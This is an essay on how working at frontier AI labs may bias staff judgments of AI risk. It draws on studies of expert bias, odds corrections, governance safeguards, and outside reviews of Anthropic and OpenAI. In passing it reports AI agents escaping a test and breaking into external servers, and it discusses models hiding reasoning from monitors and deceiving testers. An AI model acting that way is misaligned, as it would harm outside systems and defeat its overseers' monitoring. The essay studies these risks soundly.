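| This lab is more careful than its rivals | Trust from staff and governments | Little | Up |

A listener should therefore be more confident about correcting an insider's view of tractability than about correcting their risk estimate. Individual employees' interests may also differ from the company's. An engineer's shares may lose value if training stops, while a safety researcher may get a bigger budget if executives are worried.

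### What researchers have measured in other fields

Studies of nuclear waste, toxic chemicals and medicines have all found that experts' judgments vary with who employs or funds them. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities or in state and local government tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and waste than business consultants and those in federal organisations or private research laboratories. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but scientific field did not fully explain the difference between employers.

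A later survey measured a similar gap. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, asked scientists how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. Respondents could choose a threshold model, in which doses below a certain level do very little harm; a linear model, in which harm is proportional to the dose; or a model in which small doses are disproportionately harmful. Among scientists at four national laboratories, 70.2% chose the threshold model, which implies the least risk, compared with 47.7% of scientists in the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that has long raised concerns about nuclear safety.

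These figures give a rough sense of how large an affiliation discount might be. The odds that a laboratory scientist chose the threshold model (the probability that they did divided by the probability that they didn't) were about 2.4, compared with 0.9 for a member of the campaigning group, a factor of 2.6. If an unbiased group's odds would differ from both by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.6. This is only a loose guide to correcting one person's probability, because it measures how many people chose a model, not how sure they were.

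The midpoint may also be wrong. In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that the case for the linear model had strengthened. By that standard, the laboratory scientists underestimated the risk of radiation, and so did nearly half of the campaigning group.

The two groups differed much less in how cautious they wanted to be. When asked which risk model regulators should assume, 53.1% of the laboratory scientists and 50.2% of the campaigning group chose one that implied more risk than the one they believed themselves. An AI lab employee's view of which precautions a lab should take may therefore be useful alongside their estimate of the danger.

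*Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic), a short version of a 1992 article, reports a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general predict effects on people, but less confident when a test showed that a chemical caused cancer in animals. An AI researcher would show the same pattern by trusting an audit when a model passes and questioning its relevance when the model fails. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) again found, this time in Canada, that toxicologists' technical judgments were associated with their affiliation, as well as with their gender and worldview.

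Research on medicines offers the most data on how sponsorship relates to findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and medical device studies that manufacturers sponsored with those they did not. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Standard checks for bias could not explain the difference, and sponsored studies were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. An AI lab could likewise run rigorous experiments and still give the public too hopeful a picture.

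*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that even among trials paid for by companies, results favoured the sponsor more often when at least one author was from industry (91.5% of trials) than when none was (78.8%).

Sponsors' interests don't always have the expected effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 other studies. Companies may want accurate measurements before they pay for human trials, but still prefer to describe the results favourably. If AI companies behave the same way, the forecasts they use for their own planning deserve a smaller discount than their public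 statements.

### Why these gaps don't reveal their cause

Barke and colleagues thought that differences between organisations probably came from a mix of selection, peer influence and perhaps the organisations' own interests. Their survey could not separate these because it questioned scientists only after they had joined. The earlier nuclear research had the same limitation. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues got high response rates of 67% in Colorado and 75% in New Mexico, but surveyed people only once, for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report that appears to describe the same 1,011 scientists. The study of American toxicologists also surveyed people only once.

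The Cochrane review compared studies instead of people, so its results could be affected by another kind of selection, in which companies fund trials only of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this by comparing trials that tested the same combinations of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a medicine appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

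Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Adding unpublished trials shrank the gap. The published trials could mislead readers as a group even if each one was honest. Oostrom's design shows that sponsorship affects the published evidence, but it doesn't show whether the researchers changed their minds or were hopeful from the start. The gap was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. If AI labs announced their safety tests before running them, readers could at least tell when a result was missing.

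Part of the gap between lab employees' and outsiders' risk estimates may also come from what the employees have learned, and a listener shouldn't correct for that part. Suppose employees state half the odds of catastrophe that outsiders do. If evidence justified half of that gap on a logarithmic scale, a listener should multiply the employees' odds by about 1.4 (the square root of 2) instead of 2.

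### Statements against interest

A statement against someone's interest is valuable because few people would make it unless they believed it. Suppose 40% of researchers who doubt their lab's safety plan would say so publicly, while only 2% of those who trust the plan would claim to doubt it. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance that a researcher had doubts should raise that to about 90% after hearing the researcher express doubt. This is evidence only that the doubts are sincere, and the plan could still be good.

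People dispute whether labs gain from fear of AI, so an employee who says "AI could kill everyone" is not clearly speaking against the lab's interest. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is better evidence of sincerity, because it would embarrass the company whether it gained from playing the risk down or from playing it up. Hubinger still has some interest in saying so, because he leads a team whose work matters more if the problem is unsolved.

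A risk judgment is also more credible when people with different interests agree with it. Hinton, who had left Google three years earlier and no longer had an employer to please, told BBC *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". But Ball's explanation doesn't depend on a salary, because a scientist who helped invent a technology can overrate its power out of pride.

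Support for regulation is harder to interpret. A lab might back a rule out of concern, or because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Support for a rule that applied only to the largest developers would be stronger evidence of concern, because the lab would have to pay for compliance and its smaller rivals wouldn't.

### When the reasons matter more than the person

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. An expert's employer is evidence about interests and biases, so a listener who considers only the employer ignores the other four kinds. Even people who can't follow a technical argument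 may be able to see whether each expert answers objections or avoids them.

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. For example, if Anthropic's staff invented a safety method, it would be a mistake to conclude from that alone that it doesn't work. If they publish the method and the data, outsiders can test it without trusting anyone at the company. But when an employee says only that the risk is 10%, listeners have to rely on the employee's judgment, so anything that might distort that judgment is relevant. The discount for an expert's employer should therefore shrink as outsiders can check more of the expert's reasons.

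The drug trials show a limit to this advice. A listener can check every argument an insider gives, find nothing wrong, and still be misled if the insider left out the opposing arguments. It helps to ask what evidence the insider found most discouraging.

Philosophers have also debated what people should do when they discover that something irrelevant has influenced their beliefs. G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where he came to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He noticed that students at Harvard tended to reject it, and suspected that he would have too if he had gone there. He still found the Oxford arguments convincing, but was troubled that his belief seemed to depend on his choice of university. An AI researcher who chose a lab over a university, or over a campaign to ban superintelligence, could have the same worry.

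Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that learning what caused a belief undermines it as much as it seems to. He thought much of the reason for doubt comes from the disagreement of other intelligent people, which the believer often knew about already. Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), argued that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. By her test, a researcher doesn't have to give up a belief just because another career would have led to a different one. Large shareholdings are a better reason for doubt, because experiments show that people's stakes can distort their beliefs.

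### Correcting one person's figure

Suppose an insider puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a listener thinks that working at a lab halves the odds people state. The insider's odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, and the corrected probability is

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%.

The calculation uses odds because doubling probabilities can produce nonsense. If the insider had said 60%, doubling the probability would give 120%, whereas doubling the odds gives 75%. The result for the insider who said 10% depends heavily on what the listener assumes about the effect of employment:

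| Assumed effect of employment on the stated odds | Correction | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts them to a quarter | Multiply by 4 | 31% |
| Halves them | Multiply by 2 | 18% |
| Lowers them by a factor of 1.6, as in the rough radiation calculation | Multiply by 1.6 | 15% |
| No effect | None | 10% |
| Doubles them | Divide by 2 | 5% |

A listener who thinks that denial and hype are equally likely, and that either would change the odds by a factor of two, should average 18% and 5% to get about 12%. This is close to what the insider said, but the listener should be less sure of it. Someone who would support strict regulation at any risk above 1% would support it on every row of the table, so they don't need to know whether labs exaggerate or deny the risk.

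The same method works for judgments of tractability, where the direction of the employer's influence is clearer. If an insider says there is a 60% chance of solving alignment in time, and the listener thinks the insider's job has doubled the stated odds, halving them from 3 to 2 to 3 to 4 gives a corrected chance of 43%.

Some experts may already have corrected for their own bias. An employee might privately put the risk at 10%, suspect that the job has made them complacent, and double the odds, reporting 18%. A listener who doubled the odds again would arrive at 31%. Listeners can avoid this mistake by asking whether the expert has already adjusted the figure.

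### Why fifty insiders can count as two

An affiliation discount should also change how much a listener is impressed by numbers. Insiders have seen the same experiments and passed through the same hiring process, so their errors are probably correlated. If those errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of r, then n people provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. For fifty insiders with a correlation of 0.5, that is 50 / 25.5, or about two. Adding thousands more would never raise it above two. With a correlation of 0.1, the fifty would count as between eight and nine.

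Goldman argued that if a guru's disciples would repeat whatever the guru said, true or false, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Lab employees are rarely that uncritical, but an employee who checks a colleague's result with the same tools and assumptions may repeat the colleague's mistake. An outsider whose errors were fully independent would add slightly more information than the last 49 of the fifty insiders combined.

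Suppose the fifty insiders each say 10%, and three independent outsiders each say 30%. A simple average of all 53 people is 11%. If a listener corrects the insiders' figure to 18% and counts them as two people, the average rises to about 25%. That calculation assumes insiders and outsiders are equally well informed. If the insiders' errors are typically half as large because they have seen better evidence, each of the two should get four times an outsider's weight, and the average is about 21%. Access to evidence can therefore justify giving insiders more weight, even after a substantial discount.

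### Organisations that exist because they think the risk is high

Entry selection affects critics of AI too, and their employers also have interests. A group whose purpose is to prevent human extinction may find it harder to raise money if the public stops worrying. In Bensinger's survey, five people at MIRI gave an average risk of 80%, compared with 21% at OpenAI. If we treat each average as one person's answer and assume that working at MIRI doubles the odds a person states while working at OpenAI halves them, the corrected figures are 67% and 35%. The gap shrinks from 59 points to 32, which is still a large disagreement.

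Which side appears biased can depend on which group is treated as neutral. In Jenkins-Smith and colleagues' surveys, 67% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in the temporary storage of nuclear waste, as did 59% of the general public and 31% of scientists. The Sierra Club members look alarmist compared with the scientists, but much less so compared with the public.

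Organisations that study AI risk have faced the same suspicion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of a poll by AI Impacts, in which half of 2,778 researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, and some researchers thought this had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect catastrophe. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, and said vague talk of extinction was a smokescreen for more urgent problems.

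Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and pointed out that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. Given who funds her, that piece counts as a statement against interest. Refusals like Dietterich's are harder to correct for. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and roughly 14% responded. If half the field were worried, and 18% of the worried researchers responded but only 10% of the others did, 64% of the responses would come from worried researchers.

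*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, which describes how a similar filter can mislead people who debate an unusual claim. People who find the first round of arguments weak usually stop there, while those who find it convincing go on to hear a second round, and so on. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on its strength and partly on chance, so even a weak case will persuade some people at each stage. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

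For example, suppose 1,000 people hear the first argument that AI will destroy humanity, and 200 find it convincing. Only those 200 hear the second argument, which 140 accept. Those 140 then hear the third, and 112 accept it. Believers can accurately report that 80% of the people who heard all three arguments agree with them. But if all 1,000 had heard all three, and those who rejected an early argument had stuck to their view, only 11% would have believed the claim.

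Trammell found another effect more disturbing. Suppose the case has ten steps, and 85% of people accept each one, independently of the others. Only about 20% will accept all ten. Each sceptic may reject a different step, so believers can answer every objection by saying that most people disagree with it. They will feel very secure even though about four in five people reject the conclusion.

In the discussion of the post, a commenter called Raemon said critics had often engaged with the arguments, but badly. He had read their replies for four years and had come to take AI risk more seriously because many seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism was some evidence for the claim, but thought the filter limited how much anyone could learn from it. Knowledgeable critics may be scarce because the claim is true, or because people who could have become good critics lost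 interest early. Raemon had since found some critics who addressed most of the main points. They had not persuaded him the risk was small, though some had given him other ways to think about what to do.

Another contributor, 1a3orn, added that weak early arguments can drive away sceptical people, leaving fewer critics to challenge the later ones. The implausible opening letter in an advance-fee scam similarly leaves the fraudster with the most trusting readers. A rude leader can also put critics off reading further. 1a3orn thought groups could develop this way even if nobody in them intended to deceive.

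Trammell's argument applies to frontier labs too. Most people who have studied a lab's unpublished safety results found the public case for its approach convincing enough to take a job there, so it means less if they all find those results encouraging. Paying randomly chosen researchers to study the whole case, whether for a lab's methods or for the likelihood of extinction, would reveal much more about its strength than counting how many of the people who have already studied it are convinced.

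## How a developer can guard against uniform optimism

A safeguard against excess optimism helps only if it addresses the cause of the optimism. Hiring doubters achieves little if colleagues soon talk them out of their doubts for bad reasons, and a lab where nobody dissents gains little from protecting dissent. A lab needs some people who hold the main objections to take part in decisions about what to train and release, and a way for a good objection to change those decisions. It can do this without becoming pessimistic overall.

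| Safeguard | Cause it treats | How it can fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit people who doubt the plan | Entry selection | Managers keep them away from decisions | They leave sooner than other recruits, or their objections never change anything |
| Pay that doesn't depend on releases | Persuasion | Staff still gain status from a release | Staff on the new pay are as overoptimistic as staff on the old |
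| Time spent working outside | Persuasion | Staff choose hosts who agree with the lab | Their forecasts are no better when they return |
| Internal prediction markets | Persuasion | Doubters fear that managers will see their bets | Failures happen more often than prices implied |
| Exit interviews and freedom to criticise | Selective exit | Leavers stay polite to protect their references | Public letters contain complaints that the interviews missed |
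| Protected dissent | Selective exit | Managers find another reason to punish dissenters | Staff object only anonymously, or only once they have resigned |
| Outside review | All | The lab chooses the reviewer and what the public sees | Reviewers never disagree, or the lab drops those who do |
| Written conditions for changing course | All | The lab rewrites a condition that is about to apply | Conditions loosen as models approach them |

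### Recruits who really disagree

Managers sometimes ask somebody to play devil's advocate to get the benefits of dissent. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared this with real disagreement in experiments published in 2001. People who faced a genuine dissenter came up with more and better ideas than people who faced a devil's advocate. The second group tended to think of new arguments for what they already believed. Genuine dissent did better even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate privately held the view they were arguing. But the experiments studied people's thinking in short discussions among volunteers, so they don't show that organisations with more dissenters have fewer disasters.

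If the same is true at frontier labs, a hopeful employee who argues for an afternoon that iterative alignment work will fail is a poor substitute for a colleague who believes it. Such a colleague needs work they consider worthwhile. Someone who expects current methods to fail has little reason to refine them, but may be glad to look for failures, collect evidence for a public warning, or help decide which results should stop a training run.

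A large company may employ a few doubters and still have none in the meetings that matter. In the earlier hiring example, 16% of the recruits who stayed were doubters. If a lab with that mix picked five people at random to approve a release, there would be a 42% chance of picking no doubters. If 30% of the staff were doubters, the chance would be 17%. Real committees consist of senior people, who are probably more alike than the rest of the staff, so a lab should check the mix of views on its committees as well as among its staff.

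### Money, neighbours and forecasts

The engineer from earlier stood to lose $1.8 million in share value if governments halted training. If the lab replaced half of those shares with a diversified fund that kept its value either way, the potential loss would fall to $0.9 million. A lab could start with the people who approve releases and audit models. Anthropic already expects something similar of outside evaluators. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that they shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate.

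Evidence from Google suggests that share prices and colleagues could both affect employees' optimism. Google ran internal prediction markets, where employees traded contracts that paid out if a certain event happened, so a contract's price gave a rough probability of the event. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that the prices were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares were rising. Employees who sat within a few feet of one another also traded alike, which could reflect shared information as well as social influence.

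New recruits tended to take the optimistic side of these trades. If Google's optimism had come mainly from years of working there, veterans should have been more optimistic than recruits. The pattern fits better with optimists being more likely to join, although newcomers may have just been less experienced at forecasting.

Markets can also correct some of the optimism they reveal. In *Corporate prediction markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous industrial conglomerate, and found that biases generally shrank over time. Experienced and successful traders bet against the biases, and less skilled traders dropped out. At Ford, the market predicted weekly vehicle sales with a 25% lower mean squared error than the company's experts, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). That makes the typical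 error about 13% smaller, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

A frontier lab could let employees trade a contract that pays $1 if outside testers find that the next model hides its reasoning. If the contract costs 20 cents, an employee who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 20 cents on each one. Doubters can therefore earn money by being right without first having to persuade their manager. The lab would have to keep trades confidential and bar people who could cause the failure from betting on it. The method works only for questions that somebody can settle fairly soon, and it can't reward anyone for correctly predicting that AI will kill everyone.

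Money isn't the only pressure on employees' beliefs, since the debaters came to believe the side they were assigned. Leo Gao advises spending time in both environments, so a lab could pay its researchers to spend six months at an institute that disagrees with its plan, and guarantee them their jobs afterwards. Release teams could also write down the weaknesses in their own case before they argue for it. In the negotiation experiments, that exercise removed most of the gap between the two sides.

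### Letting people object, or leave and explain why

Exit interviews are most useful if someone outside the lab conducts them and reports directly to the board. A resigning employee may not want to criticise a manager whose reference they need, so the interviewer should ask again six months later. OpenAI once made departing employees sign away their right to criticise it, and the lab should also promise in writing never to do the same.

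California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

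The law protects reports only from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so many engineers may not qualify. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or independent evaluators. And a researcher who thinks the lab's alignment plan will fail in three years may have no specific danger or breach to report, although a lab with uniformly optimistic staff most needs to hear this kind of doubt.

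### The dismissals at OpenAI

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts.

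OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no details of what they had shared.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI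 fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A lab has good reasons to protect its secrets and may not be free to discuss individual employees. But it can also enforce a sensible rule more strictly against people who cause trouble. An independent investigator could test for that by checking how OpenAI treated staff who shared equally sensitive material for commercial reasons.

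OpenAI has also had earlier disputes over dismissals. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov. A brief KFGO report describes a safety executive who lost her job after opposing the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". Three disputes are too few to show a pattern of retaliation, especially without data on how often OpenAI dismisses other staff for similar reasons.

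The dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified. The researchers said OpenAI's culture had encouraged open disagreement about safety, and feared that the way the company communicated about their dismissals had discouraged it. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares if the company fired her. If she comes to believe that the chance of being fired for an objection is 5% rather than 1%, her expected loss from speaking up rises from $20,000 to $100,000. She can't reduce that risk by following the rules unless she knows which rule her colleagues broke.

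A lab could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance what its staff may tell evaluators, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. If the reviewer approved every dismissal without interviewing the employee, that would suggest the review gave staff no real protection.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic practised having others check its judgment of its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) estimated the risk that a model acting on its own misaligned goals would contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and the company's other models was very low but not quite negligible. METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed drafts of the report, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal team's review.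 That team had all the same information and did its own analysis. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, it disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR began by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look innocent. Such training could teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine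 minor ones.

METR's question led Anthropic to correct a reassuring belief that its own staff could have checked. Bowman and colleagues also said the exercise supported changes to how the company trains its models. However, METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it finished. It still thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, but considered this unlikely.

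The pilot was also an easy test of whether Anthropic would accept an unwelcome verdict. Opus 4 had not reached the capability level at which Anthropic's policy required such a report, so the policy did not yet rely on it, as Anthropic (2025) acknowledged. The reviewers also agreed with the main conclusion. A more revealing case came in May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR got more access later that year despite having disagreed with Anthropic in public.

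### The missing evidence in METR's November assessment

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version that a speed-up of more than twofold was plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private one.

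METR then spent eleven weeks investigating AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews, took no payment, and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

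Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information before METR published. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company reasoned that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose relying on redacted evidence, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

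A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

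The redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of checking the evidence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Its control over what it publishes also varies. Anthropic made no changes to METR's 2025 review, but METR (2026) noted that the company could review and edit its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved it.

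Social ties make METR's agreement with Anthropic less informative. They don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its criticism of the February report suggests that it isn't captive. But if METR and Anthropic were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.33 independent judges instead of two. A second evaluator with the same access, chosen by a government or parliament, would help more than a larger team from METR.

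OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### The power to stop a launch

Reviewers can find a problem and still lack the power to act on it. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for images of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. It recommended creating an independent authority, with its own funding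 and no responsibility for costs or schedules, to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

NASA set up such an authority, and in 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because of the remaining risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the crew came home safely. The new structure made their objections public but didn't give the two officials a veto.

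The shuttle's record after the accident is only weak evidence that independent authority prevents accidents. NASA lost no shuttles in the 22 flights before the programme ended, but it had lost only two in the first 113, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA also changed the foam and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, either of which could have prevented an accident.

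OpenAI moved away from this arrangement in 2026 by putting safety under its research leadership, according to The Next Web. Safety staff who work closely with researchers may notice problems earlier, but their boss is also responsible for research progress. Later that year, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

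These changes respond to part of David Robinson's criticism that OpenAI relied on trial and error. In his example, though, two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped a training run, and a faster switch doesn't make people give the order sooner. A safety case can also fail if everyone who writes and reviews it is optimistic. If no model were ever delayed by a weak safety case, either the models would be unusually safe or the reviews would be too lenient.

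### Conditions written in advance

A lab can judge a danger more calmly before it has spent a billion dollars on the model that poses it, so it might commit in advance to stop training stronger models if two in a row still deceive outside testers after researchers have tried to fix the problem. The commitment should specify the tests, who interprets them, and what has to happen before training resumes. Otherwise people who want to continue can argue that a bad result does not quite meet the condition for stopping.

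Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was a condition of this kind. The promise would have been hardest to keep in the situation it was made for. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do may also be unwise if less careful companies would then take the lead. But a lab that thinks so can write down from the start what its rivals would have to do to release it from the promise. It could also require a six-month delay before loosening any condition, so that it can't rewrite a rule just before the rule applies.

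Written thresholds can still be useful when people disagree about whether a lab has reached them, because outsiders can compare each reading of the evidence with the same rule. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essay on AI systems that improve themselves, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

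### Why careful employees may not make a careful company

Even if every employee judged the risks correctly, the company could still take bad ones. Financially, a company that destroys the world is no worse off than one that goes bankrupt, since both are worth nothing. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of bankruptcy, while waiting carries no chance of catastrophe but a 15% chance of bankruptcy. Nearly everyone else would want the company to wait, but if it cared only about its own value, it would release the model, because a 10% chance of ending up worthless is better than a 15% chance.

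Employees who want their company to delay a release may not be able to make it wait. Suppose the release needs 80 of the company's 100 engineers, and all 100 privately oppose it. If one refuses to help, the company replaces him and goes ahead, so he loses his job without stopping the release. Twenty-one engineers could stop it by refusing together, but to find the other twenty, he would have to reveal his views before he knew whether anyone shared them. A company can also keep a worrying test result within a small team, so that the other engineers act responsibly on incomplete information.

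Staff can organise quickly when they know what their colleagues think, though not always in support of oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff, many of whom held valuable shares.

Anthropic has given some power to people with less to gain from a release. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. But a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, and amendments can change the trust's powers. The trustees would also need good information and a willing board to stop a training run.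 If they never appointed anyone who doubted Anthropic's plan, or learned of dangerous test results only after a release, they would do little to correct the company's optimism.
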